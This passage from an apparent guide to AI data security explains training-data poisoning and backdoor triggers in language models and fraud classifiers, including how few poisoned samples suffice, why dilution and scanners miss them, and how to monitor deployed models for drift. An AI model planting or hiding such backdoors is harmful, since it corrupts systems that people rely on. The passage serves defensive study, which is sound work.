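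They tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its answers, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

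The experiment is limited because thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards and gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that this study and its early successors tested only what chatbots write, and examines AI agents, which also take actions.

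Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen page into a training set, rather than the number of documents required. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. The company considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data, though this only helps developers who do inspect it.

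### Outnumbering poisoned samples with clean ones

When there are few poisoned samples, the data security sheet advises developers to add clean data until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' results contradict this advice for backdoors, even with very few poisoned samples.

They also tested fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, answer harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Their results fit the formula

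success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*p*)

where *n* is the number of training examples and *p* is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. A hundred times as much data costs the attacker four more examples. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

The fraud model example suggests why dilution fails. The unusual employer code on the fraud ring's invented claims has its own weight in the model, and only claims with that code affect the weight directly. Ten million more ordinary claims would leave the weight roughly unchanged, while a few correctly labelled fraudulent claims with the same code would move it back towards the correct value. The agencies suggest creating extra data by slightly varying existing samples, but this would not supply those correctly labelled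 claims and could multiply the poisoned ones.

Training on clean data after the poisoned data works better. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. In another test, the trigger made GPT-3.5 switch from English to German, and about 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, unlike a developer facing an unknown backdoor. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training.

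*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found a similar weakening when the poison was the kind of text an attacker could post in public discussions. When such text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 65 million parameters chose the answer promoted in the poisoned text 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model. After training on example instructions and answers, the gap fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of its original size. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained.

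Adding clean text does help against corruption that has no trigger and only makes a model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse a model became at predicting clean text when a share *ε* of its training text was corrupted. The damage was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If the amount of corrupted text is fixed and small, doubling the clean text roughly halves *ε* and divides the damage by about 2^*a*.

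### The recommended checks

NCSC-NZ and its partners advise developers to first quarantine outside data, keeping it on isolated machines until it passes basic tests. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a list of changes to the guidance, shows that they added this step in March 2026. Quarantine stops malware in a downloaded file from spreading, but it does nothing about false labels, however long it lasts. The delay gives the source time to discover a break-in, although the university in the earlier example announced its break-in three months after the supplier downloaded the data. Few developers would wait that long, and they also have to pay for the separate machines.

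The guidance calls for automated tools that scan quarantined data for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. A scanner can recognise known malware or a sentence that orders a language model to ignore its instructions, but a fraudulent claim labelled "honest" matches no such pattern. The developer cannot search for the trigger either, because they do not know what it is, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites research showing that it need not appear in the training data at all. Scanning takes little staff time, but NCSC-NZ warns that it can be hard to verify how well AI security tools work. The benefits agency could ask its supplier to plant fifty poisoned claims in a copy of the dataset and report how many the scanner finds.

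Anomaly detection flags records that differ statistically from the rest. It would probably catch the gibberish documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, because random tokens look nothing like normal text. It could easily miss the fraud ring's claims, which look ordinary individually. To find them, the supplier would have to group the claims by employer code and notice that one code has several hundred claims and no fraud.

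The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 300 of ten million claims are poisoned, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the genuine claims. It would flag about 100,000 claims, but only 270 of them, or about one in 370, would be poisoned. Staff cannot investigate that many, so the supplier would be tempted to delete them all. That would remove genuine claims from people with unusual circumstances and make the model less reliable for those people.

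Deduplication removes repeated records. NSA and its partners recommend it mainly because duplicates make a model fit its training data too closely, and they give no figures for how much poisoned data it removes. Deduplication would have stopped the image attack described above, in which 1,000 captions shared one picture, but an attacker could get around this by altering each copy slightly. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents had only the trigger in common, so deduplication would probably miss them.

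Finding near-duplicates also takes a lot of computing. Ten million claims form about 50 trillion pairs, so programs first sort similar records into groups and compare only within each group. Some near-duplicates are genuine separate claims, such as two from the same household, and deleting them makes the data less accurate.

Sanitisation means filtering out unwanted records, training on a sample of the data, and normalising values, for example by putting all amounts on the same scale. The agencies want developers to do this before every training run. Filtering and normalising limit the influence of extreme values, but an ordinary-looking poisoned claim passes through both. Sampling may still help because it reduces the *number* of poisoned records. A random third of a dataset with 250 poisoned documents would contain about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment.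 They did not test sampling, though, and the developer would give up two thirds of the data. An attacker could also plant three times as many documents.

For web crawls, NSA and its partners recommend relying on agreement across independent sources. For example, a developer might trust a picture's caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. This would stop an attacker who has bought one expired domain, but one who posts the same message on dozens of forums might still succeed. Sites that copy from each other are also not independent. The agencies are recommending a method that Carlini and colleagues proposed but had not tested, leaving it to future work.

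This check also discards true information that appears in only one place. The developer has to run it before deduplication, which removes the repetition it relies on. It does not work directly for benefit claims, because each claim exists only in the agency's files. The nearest equivalent is to have a second investigator check a sample of the labels, which is slow but would also catch honest mistakes.

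The check that takes the most computing is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare them. If the supplier trains one model with the university's claims and one without, a large difference in their scores is a reason to investigate those claims. NCSC-NZ and its partners use the comparison to find bad data. In the 2025 sheet, NSA and its partners instead combine the models' answers so that the clean models outvote a poisoned one.

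Comparing the models reveals a backdoor only if some test inputs contain the trigger. The supplier can improve its chances of finding one by scoring the university's claims with the model that wasn't trained on them. Any claim labelled "honest" that gets a very high fraud score deserves a second look. Neither comparing nor voting helps if all the models were adapted from the same poisoned public model. Training five small fraud models is cheap, but training five large language models would be too expensive for almost everyone. NCSC-NZ accepts that the method may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

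### Ordinary quality faults

Much of the advice concerns accidental faults. Metadata, the information that describes the data, may be missing. A file of old claims might not show whether an amount is weekly or monthly, or whether a label reflects the investigator's first verdict or the result of an appeal. The agencies advise checking that metadata is complete before training and filling any gaps from trusted outside sources, which also need checking.

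A sample can also be unrepresentative. If nearly all the old claims came from cities, the fraud model will make more mistakes with rural ones. The agencies recommend regularly auditing the training data and recording biased results that users observe. Audits need something to compare the data with, such as the agency's figures for all claimants, and those figures may not exist for a new kind of claim.

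Overlap between training and test data makes a model look better than it is. If the same claims appear in both sets, the model can score well by memorising them. Near-duplicates have the same effect, for example when a claimant reapplies every year with almost identical details. The supplier should remove duplicates before splitting the data, and keep all of one person's claims in the same set. The supplier cannot easily rule out overlap between its test data and a public model's training data unless the model's developer has disclosed that training data.

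NCSC-NZ and its partners include low-quality data among the security risks, although they label it "not an intentional attack". A likely reason is that the data security sheet uses the US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which is how far people can trust data because of its origins and its conformity with the rules for it. By that definition, a careless error damages integrity as an attack does.

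This is reasonable for a fraud detector. Fraudsters who discover that the model is weak on rural claims can submit rural claims. An inflated test score can lead the agency to accept a detector that misses fraud. An attacker could also target the metadata. Editing the note that explains whether "1" means fraudulent or honest could reverse the meaning of every label without changing any claims.

The case for treating poor data quality as a security problem is weaker when attackers can't exploit the fault. For example, in their advice on bias, the agencies cite a US executive order against "ideological bias" in government AI, which serves a policy aim rather than a security one.

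Treating quality checks as security checks can also give false reassurance. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random error but can fail after a tiny amount of deliberate poisoning. A dataset with complete metadata, no duplicates and a balanced sample could still contain the fraud ring's claims. A supplier that offers a data quality report as evidence against poisoning should also report how well its checks detected poisoned records it had planted.

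## Monitoring a deployed model for drift

Checks on the training data end once a model goes into service, but the claims it scores keep changing. The system operator therefore has to watch for drift as long as the model is in use. The agencies and standards bodies agree on this but give little advice on how to do it.

### What the documents ask for

The logging that the European standard requires (provision 5.4.2-1) may not be enough to measure drift. ETSI says the logs are for supporting security compliance, investigating incidents and fixing vulnerabilities. It does not list measuring drift as a purpose, or expressly mention the inputs a model receives and the scores it returns. The benefits agency could arguably conform by logging only what its staff do, which would leave it without the data to measure drift.

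The standard recommends, but does not require, analysing the logs for drift (5.4.2-2). It likewise recommends that operators and developers monitor performance over time to detect sudden or gradual changes that could affect security (5.4.2-4). ETSI sets no interval for either task, although it recommends that developers suggest a review frequency in their documentation.

In 2023, NCSC and CISA advised logging a deployed model's inputs, as far as privacy law allows, and suggested testing for inputs outside the range of the training data.

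The NSA and its partners say the most about drift, but they ask only for "meaningful statistical methods" and name no statistic or threshold. They tell operators to compare the distribution of the training data with that of the "test data". In machine learning, test data usually means examples held back before deployment, so an operator who followed the advice literally could compare two old datasets and never check live data. The agencies let operators decide how often to check, except in high-stakes uses such as healthcare, where they call for continuous monitoring of performance and direct analysis of the inputs.

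*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report from March 2026, draws on three workshops and 87 papers to list what makes monitoring difficult. The difficulties in checking that a system still works as intended are setting baselines and thresholds, detecting drift, obtaining correct answers to compare with, and the effort of tracking a system for a long time. The report collects practitioners' views, with a focus on generative AI, so it does not measure how common each problem is. It also does not recommend any baselines or thresholds.

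An operator therefore has to choose the reference data, the measurements, the time window, the statistic and the threshold, and then put somebody in charge.

### Changes in inputs, in class frequencies and in the relation between them

Let *x* be the facts on a claim and *y* the correct verdict, honest or fraudulent. The joint distribution of the two can be written in two ways:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*) P(*x* | *y*)

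If P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) does not, the agency receives a different mix of claims, but each kind of claim is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It reduces the model's accuracy if the new mix contains more of the kinds of claims that the model often gets wrong.

Label shift occurs when P(*y*) changes but P(*x* | *y*) does not. In this case, fraud becomes more or less common but fraudulent claims look the same as before. Suppose fraud rises from 2% of claims to 4%. The odds of fraud roughly double for every claim, so a claim that correctly scored 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) should now score about 0.89 (odds of about 8 to 1). The model still ranks claims in the right order, but its scores are too low, so some claims that staff should see fall below the 0.8 cut-off.

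Label shift and concept drift both change P(*y* | *x*), but label shift does so in a regular way that the agency can correct by adjusting the scores. Concept drift in general has no such simple correction.

The NSA and its partners define data drift as a change in the inputs, yet one of the three example causes they give is a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. After a merger, for instance, staff open different files, and a security system may mistake this for an attack. Comparing inputs from before and after the merger would show that access patterns had changed, but not that the new patterns were harmless.

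### Choosing reference data, measurements and a time window

For the fraud model, a sample of all the claims that arrived in the first months of service is a better reference than the training data, provided the agency has confirmed that the model worked well in that period. The supplier trained the model on investigated claims, and investigators choose suspicious ones, so ordinary live claims would look different from the training data on the first day, before anything had drifted. If claims vary with the season, the reference should eventually cover a full year.

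The agency should keep the reference fixed. If it compares each month only with the month before, a change of 1% a month never looks large, even after three years. Comparing with the previous month as well still helps to show when a change began. The agency should also hash and sign the reference, because anyone who can edit it can hide drift. For some statistics it needs to keep only the share of claims in each range of values, which avoids storing old claimants' personal data.

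The measurements should include the model's inputs, the share of missing values in each field, and the scores. The scores are the easiest to monitor, because there is one per claim and every input that matters affects it. But two changes that push the scores in opposite directions can hide a problem. Measuring each input separately misses changes in the relationships between inputs. For example, if young claimants used to have low rents and old claimants high ones, and the pattern reverses, the distributions of age and rent can both stay the same.

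A short window reveals a sudden fault sooner, while a long one reveals smaller changes because it contains more claims. Suppose a field is normally blank on 1% of claims, and a fault in the phone app leaves it blank on every claim for one day. The failure is obvious in a one-day window, but in a 30-day window the blank share rises only to about 4%, which wouldn't trigger an alert in many monitoring systems. The agency could run a daily check for faults and a monthly one for gradual drift. Windows of whole weeks avoid false alarms caused by the difference between weekdays and weekends.

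### The population stability index

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to monitor credit-scoring models. To calculate it, the agency divides a measurement into ranges, called bins, and compares the share of claims in each:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is the expected share from the reference data, *a* is the actual share in the live data, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over all the bins. Both factors are positive when a share rises and negative when it falls, so any change in a bin's share adds to the total.

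Suppose the agency records the age of each claimant's bank account and divides the ages into four bins, each holding 25% of the reference claims. After the phone app launches, younger people with newer accounts apply, and the bins' shares of live claims become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from newest accounts to oldest.

| Age of account | Reference share *e* | Live share *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
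|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest quarter | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second quarter | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third quarter | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Oldest quarter | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.23** |

The oldest accounts contribute most to the index because their share fell by more than half. If their share had fallen to zero, the index would have been infinite. To avoid this, analysts merge empty bins with their neighbours or add a small number to each count.

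By convention, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change, and more than 0.25 a significant one. In *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, part of the documentation for the statistics package Minitab, 0.2 already means that two distributions are severely different. The phone app's 0.23 is therefore moderate or severe, depending on which convention the agency follows.

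Neither convention has much of a basis. They are rules of thumb that ignore the number of claims and the number of bins, although both affect the result. If nothing has changed, and the samples contain *n* and *m* claims in *B* bins, the index still averages about

(*B* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)

With ten bins and 100 claims in each sample, the index expected from chance alone is 0.18, so the agency would see "moderate" drift even if there were none. With 100,000 claims in each sample, it is 0.00018. An index of 0.05 would then be nearly 300 times what chance produces, but the convention would still class it as little change. Minitab warns that the index tends to rise with sample size, but with fixed bins the part due to chance falls. Minitab's suggestion to consider changing the thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance is sounder.

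### Large samples and repeated tests

A significance test accounts for sample size. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits measurements such as rent or age, which can take many values. For each value *v*, it compares the shares of reference and live claims that are at or below *v*. The test statistic *D* is the largest gap between the two shares. In the bank account example, half the reference claims but 70% of the live ones fall in the two newest quarters, so *D* is at least 0.20.

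With *n* claims in each sample, the test flags a difference at the 5% level if *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*). At this level, the test gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The limit is 0.061 for 1,000 claims per sample and 0.0061 for 100,000.

Large samples therefore make the test sensitive to trivial changes. Suppose rents follow a bell curve with an average of £600 and a standard deviation of £100, and the average then rises by £3. This gives a *D* of about 0.012. The test would usually miss this change with 1,000 claims in each sample but would almost certainly flag it with 100,000, although a £3 rise is very unlikely to affect fraud detection. The PSI for the same change is below 0.001.

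Repeating the test across many fields also produces many false alarms. If the agency tests 200 independent fields every day at the 5% level and nothing has drifted, it can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day. If the fields are related, the average is the same, but the alarms come in clusters. Staff will soon stop investigating alarms if ten a day turn out to be false.

The agency can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a level of 0.025% for each field. It would then get a false alarm on about one day in twenty, but would miss more of the small changes. If it tested only the twenty fields with the most influence on the score, it would miss fewer small changes in those fields. Requiring both a significant test result and a PSI above a minimum also helps, because an alarm then means a change is both real and large.

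To set that minimum, the agency can calculate the index for past fortnights in which the model worked well and choose a value that few of them exceeded. A year contains only 26 fortnights, so the first threshold will be rough. The agency should also check that the threshold is low enough. It could take a copy of the reference claims, convert some of the weekly rents to monthly ones, and see how many it has to change before the alarm sounds.

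### Concept drift and late answers

Input tests compare the current distribution of inputs, P(*x*), with an earlier one, so they can miss concept drift, which can leave P(*x*) almost unchanged. Suppose that of every 10,000 claims, 1,000 have a new bank account, and 200 of those are fraudulent, as are 90 of the other 9,000. The model has learned to associate new accounts with fraud. Fraudsters notice, and 180 of them switch to older accounts.

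Now 20 of the 820 claims with new accounts are fraudulent, as are 270 of the other 9,180. The fraud rate among new accounts has fallen from 20% to about 2%, and among the rest it has nearly tripled. The link the model learned between new accounts and fraud no longer holds, but the share of claims with new accounts has fallen only from 10% to 8.2%, and the PSI is 0.004. A significance test on 10,000 claims would detect the fall in share, but wouldn't show that it matters more than the £3 rise in rents. The total number of fraudulent claims has not changed either.

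Confirming whether the fraud model has drifted requires knowing which claims were actually fraudulent. That information arrives late, and only for claims that score above 0.8, so the figures never include fraud among lower-scoring claims.

The most reliable remedy is to quickly investigate a small random sample of all claims. If 2% of low-scoring claims are fraudulent, a sample of 500 such claims should contain about ten fraudulent ones, and the estimated rate will have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. That is too imprecise to detect small changes but enough to detect a tripling of the rate. The agency has to pay for investigations that mostly find nothing, and some honest claimants have to answer questions they would otherwise not have faced.

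The mix of claims in the sample must match the mix the model currently handles. Suppose the model gets 8% of paper claims and 20% of app claims wrong, and the agency always checks 90 paper claims and 10 app claims. It will measure an error rate of 9.2%. If app claims grow from 10% to 90% of the total, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the agency will still measure 9.2%. An input test would show that the quotas were out of date.

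The agency can use results from investigations that close within 60 days if it compares them with results from earlier cases that also closed within 60 days, because cases that close this quickly are probably simpler than the rest.

Meanwhile, the agency can track indicators that stand in for the correct answers. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, recommends tracking shifts in predicted risk, confidence and input statistics, and periodically revalidating the model on new cases. For the fraud model, it would also help the agency to track successful appeals and how often staff overrule a high score.

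The share of claims that the model flags can even give an estimate of how common fraud is. If the model flags a share *t* of fraudulent claims and a share *f* of honest ones, and flags a share *q* of all claims, then

fraud rate = (*q* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

If the model flags 60% of fraudulent claims (*t*) and 1% of legitimate ones (*f*), a rise in flagged claims from 2.2% to 3.4% means fraud has roughly doubled, from 2% to 4% of claims. This estimate is right only if fraudulent claims still look the way they did before, so it works for label shift but not for concept drift.

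### Evidence from hospitals

Much of the published evidence on drift in real data comes from medicine. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), which the NSA and its partners cite for their advice on healthcare, tested whether a monitor would detect the arrival of COVID-19 without being given any diagnoses. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken between 2016 and 2020.

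The researchers monitored a model that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia, in X-rays. Their monitor reduced each X-ray to a list of 512 numbers and appended the model's 14 outputs. It then compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from an earlier one using maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of points. To judge whether the distance could be due to chance, the researchers mixed the two sets, split them at random many times, and counted how often a random split gave a distance at least as large.

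The monitor detected the first wave of COVID-19, with some delay, but the model's average accuracy across the 14 findings barely changed. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it. They conclude that average performance is a poor guide to drift.

The result could also mean that the alarm was unnecessary, since the model performed as well as before. But COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so a stable average could not show how the model performed on the new disease. When the researchers altered the mix of hospitals, the averages changed by less than 3%, hiding larger changes in the scores for some findings.

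In the experiments with artificial drift, the monitor's sensitivity depended on sample size. With 4,000 X-rays in each set, it detected the change when an extra 40% of them came from men, but with 500 it detected no change at any level up to 50%. Sensitivity also varied between age groups. An extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients over 65 it took an extra 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, so a warning may come too late.

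The fraud model uses rows of data, so a study of patient records is a closer match. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death in hospital within two weeks. The study's monitor compared only the model's outputs, again without correct answers. It detected differences between age groups and changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, but it detected nothing when two hospitals upgraded a third test.

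When the researchers compared the pandemic as a whole with the years before it, the monitor detected no shift. When they changed only the window, to a rolling 14 days, it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Some of these shifts worsened the model's performance. With the changes in blood tests, its AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Subasri and colleagues simulated the monitoring on past records, so the study does not show how hospital staff would have responded to the alarms.

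An alarm can also correctly detect a change that is irrelevant. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) applied 30 controlled changes, such as blurring and rotation, to chest X-rays and ran the altered images through two public models. A monitor tracking the models' internal representation of each image raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one tracking the outputs raised an alarm in 52%.

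The researchers then changed the internal representation in a way that mathematically could not affect the outputs. The internal monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. Both models had fallen short of the study's quality standard, but two better models gave the same result. The researchers also deliberately shifted the outputs of the better models. The internal monitor missed all six of these shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones.

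The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* explains that whether a shift is benign depends on where it falls relative to the model's decision boundary. A rise in rents among claims that score 0.1 leaves the decisions unchanged, but a rise among claims that score 0.79 may push many across the cut-off. Badea and colleagues recommend that an alarm state what it measures. The agency should therefore report changes in inputs and changes in scores separately, and call neither a loss of accuracy until it has correct answers to check the model against.

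### Text inputs to language models

Suppose the agency also runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. Its inputs are sentences, which do not fall into bins. The operator can measure simple properties such as length and language, or use software to turn each question into a list of numbers and compare the lists, as the X-ray studies did with images. It can also sort the questions into categories and count the questions in each.

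*Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft uses categories to detect drift in office software with hundreds of millions of users. For privacy reasons, the developers cannot read users' requests. Instead, a language model inside a protected environment labels each interaction on 21 dimensions, including the user's intent, the subject and the expected length of the answer. Only the labels leave that environment. The system counts them every day and compares the counts with the set of test questions that Microsoft uses to evaluate the product.

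The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of shares *P* and *O*, with *M* as the average of the two,

distance = √( [½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *o* ln(*o*/*m*)] / ln 2 )

The distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with no category in common. Unlike the PSI, it stays finite when a category is empty, which matters because new kinds of request often start with a share of zero. For the bank account example, it is 0.20.

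To make the numbers easier to interpret, the system shuffles the shares among the categories 50,000 times and works out the average distance. It then calculates

alignment = 1 − (actual distance / average shuffled distance)

and counts any negative result as zero. Levit and colleagues call a score of at least two thirds good and one below a third bad, which is as arbitrary as the thresholds for the PSI. An operator who copies the method should avoid reference categories of equal size. Shuffling then makes no difference to the distance, so the score is zero however small the drift. The four equal bins in the bank account example would have this fault.

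The system combines the 21 scores into one, giving more weight to dimensions that experts consider important and less to those that largely repeat others. Microsoft reports a combined score of about 0.9 between its synthetic test questions and real use. This shows that the test questions resemble real requests on those dimensions, but not that the software answers them well. The system would miss a new kind of request that fits the existing labels. If Microsoft changed the model that assigns the labels, the counts could shift even if users' requests stayed the same.

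The chatbot can also suffer concept drift. When the government changes the benefit rules in April, claimants may ask the same questions as in March, but the correct answers are different. The operator therefore has to monitor the answers as well as the questions. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests tracking the answers' length, their similarity to a set of baseline answers, task-specific measures of quality, and user satisfaction. Similarity to old answers would be misleading here, because the chatbot would score best if it kept repeating the March rules. A better check is to ask the chatbot a fixed list of questions whose correct answers somebody updates whenever the rules change.

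### Who does the monitoring

Participants in the NIST workshops repeatedly asked who should monitor AI systems and who can act on the results. They also questioned how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Rao and colleagues do not answer these questions. They report that monitoring can be expensive, that organisations struggle to hire people qualified to do it, and that logs are often scattered across several systems.

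*Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, suggests in its title that responsibility for monitoring can go unassigned. Participants commonly reported problems with drift, such as a model that worked well for one group of patients and failed for others.

ETSI recommends performance monitoring to both operators and developers, so its guidance doesn't settle who should monitor the fraud model either. The supplier knows the model and may see the same drift at several customers, while the agency has the investigators' verdicts, which are needed to measure accuracy. If the contract doesn't assign monitoring, each can assume that the other is doing it.

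The agency should name one person to receive the alarms and a deputy to cover absences, and set a time limit for responding. That person needs access to the verdicts and the authority to send claims to staff instead of the model while an alarm is unresolved. If the supplier runs the monitoring, it has an incentive to set thresholds high, because every alarm raises doubts about its product. In that case, the agency should approve the thresholds and keep its own copy of the reference data so that it can recalculate a few results.

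To check whether anyone is monitoring the model, the agency can ask for the past year's results: the dates of each window, the values, the alarms and who closed them. A year with no alarms on 200 fields would be suspicious. The agency can also have a batch of altered claims run through a test copy of the system without warning the person in charge, and time how long that person takes to call.

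## Deciding what a drift alarm means and responding to it

When a drift alarm goes off, the benefits agency knows that its claims or scores have changed, but not why. The cause could be a broken data feed, a new group of claimants, a new kind of fraud or an attack on the model. A response that suits one cause can make another worse. For example, retraining helps against a new kind of fraud, but after an attack it could train the model on more of the attacker's false claims.

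### Gradual and abrupt changes

As a rule of thumb, NSA and its partners suggest that gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to come from someone trying to compromise the model. They reason that attackers often want large effects quickly.

Their own examples of drift don't fit the rule. One is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which raises every distance by 61% overnight. The others are a company merger and a type of malware new to an antivirus product, and either can appear within a day. The fraud model would have the same problem if a software update sent it monthly rents instead of weekly ones, so that a rent of £150 became £650.

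Attacks can also be slow. Someone who slips 20 false claims a month into the training data adds 240 in a year. That is close to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in language models, although a fraud scorer may need more or fewer. A backdoor may also cause no alarm until somebody uses its trigger.

How sudden a change looks depends partly on the monitor. With a rolling 30-day window, a feed that breaks overnight appears as a 30-day slope, because each day adds only one more day of bad data to the window. If an agency checks only once a month, a change that built up over four weeks appears as a single jump. Staff should plot daily figures before calling a change gradual or abrupt.

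If attacks are rare, most abrupt changes will still be harmless. Suppose that 2% of alarms come from attacks, and that 80% of attacks but only 30% of harmless changes are abrupt. About 5% of abrupt alarms would then come from attacks, roughly nine times the 0.6% for gradual alarms.

The rule is still useful for deciding how fast to act. An abrupt change can do a lot of damage in a few days. Staff can also compare its date with the dates of software releases, rule changes and unusual logins. But the agency shouldn't use the rule to decide whether to check for tampering. ETSI's advice on monitoring covers both kinds of change and does not assign a cause to either.

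### Finding the cause

Before anyone repairs anything, the agency should save the model file, the recent inputs and scores, and the logs, because a repair can destroy evidence. AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a May 2026 workshop. This is a bigger problem for the chatbot than for the fraud model, which always gives the same claim the same score unless somebody changes the model or the software around it.

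The data pipeline, the software that carries claims from the form to the model, is the best place to start because faults there are quick to find. Staff can run the saved reference claims through the live system. If the scores differ from the saved ones, the model or its software has changed, and a hash of the model file shows which. If the scores match, staff can compare what claimants entered with what the model received for twenty recent claims. A unit error is easy to recognise because every value in one field is wrong by the same factor (4.33 for weekly and monthly rents) while the other fields look normal.

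If the pipeline is sound, the agency should check whether the population it serves has changed. Suppose paper claims score 0.10 on average and app claims score 0.20. If app claims grow from 10% to 60% of all claims, the overall average should rise from 0.11 to 0.16 even if neither group has changed. The new mix would therefore fully explain an observed average of 0.16, but an average of 0.21 would mean that something else is adding 0.05. The agency also needs to confirm that the new mix has a legitimate outside cause, such as the app's launch or a factory closure, because a fraud ring that submits thousands of claims would change the mix too.

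The next step is to compare the scores with correct outcomes. Investigators check a random sample of recent claims, and the agency scores the same claims with an older version of the model. If the older version catches frauds that the current one misses, the supplier should examine the training data it added between the two versions. If both versions miss them, fraudsters have probably changed their methods. Neither result is conclusive. An honest mistake can make a new version worse, and both versions can be trained on data from the same poisoned source.

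Staff check for signs of tampering last because many are hard to interpret until ordinary causes have been ruled out. Suppose several of the missed frauds carry the same rare employer code. The agency can add that code to fifty known fraudulent claims and score them again. If their scores fall from about 0.9 to 0.2, the code may be a backdoor trigger. The scores may also have fallen because the code belongs to an employer whose staff filed honest claims in the past. The supplier therefore has to look up the training claims with that code and find out who added them and when. Labels that do not match any verdict, unsigned dataset entries and edited reference data also suggest tampering.

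### When to call the security team

Some evidence justifies a call before staff have finished these checks. In slides from May 2026, NIST proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Its working definition of an attack covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system "without lawful authority". In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, similarly lists data drift as an unintentional failure and data poisoning as an intentional one. These categories help classify an incident afterwards, but staff handling an alarm do not yet know anyone's intentions.

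The agency therefore needs triggers that staff can observe. Staff should call the security team immediately if a hash or signature does not match, part of a log is missing, labels have changed with no record of who changed them, or one code sharply lowers the scores of known frauds. They should also call if nobody has explained an abrupt change by the end of the next working day.

Fraud investigators should handle fraudsters who have only changed their methods, because they have deceived the model without tampering with it. However, dozens of claims that differ in only one detail may mean that somebody is testing what lowers the fraud score, and the security team should be told.

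### Responses and their risks

If the feed is at fault, the agency should correct it and leave the model unchanged. It then has to rescore the claims that arrived during the fault, because it may have paid or stopped some of them wrongly. The main risk is correcting the error twice. If the agency divides rents by 4.33 to convert them from monthly to weekly, and the office that sends them later fixes its own software, a weekly rent of £150 will reach the model as about £35.

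Adjusting the threshold takes minutes and suits label shift, where only the fraud rate changes. If fraud has doubled, a claim that scores 0.67 now has a true fraud probability of about 0.8, so the agency would lower its threshold from 0.8 to 0.67. If the model no longer ranks fraudulent claims above honest ones, lowering the threshold would just lead staff to investigate more honest people. A lower threshold also raises the share of claims the model flags, so the agency has to reset any monitor that tracks that share.

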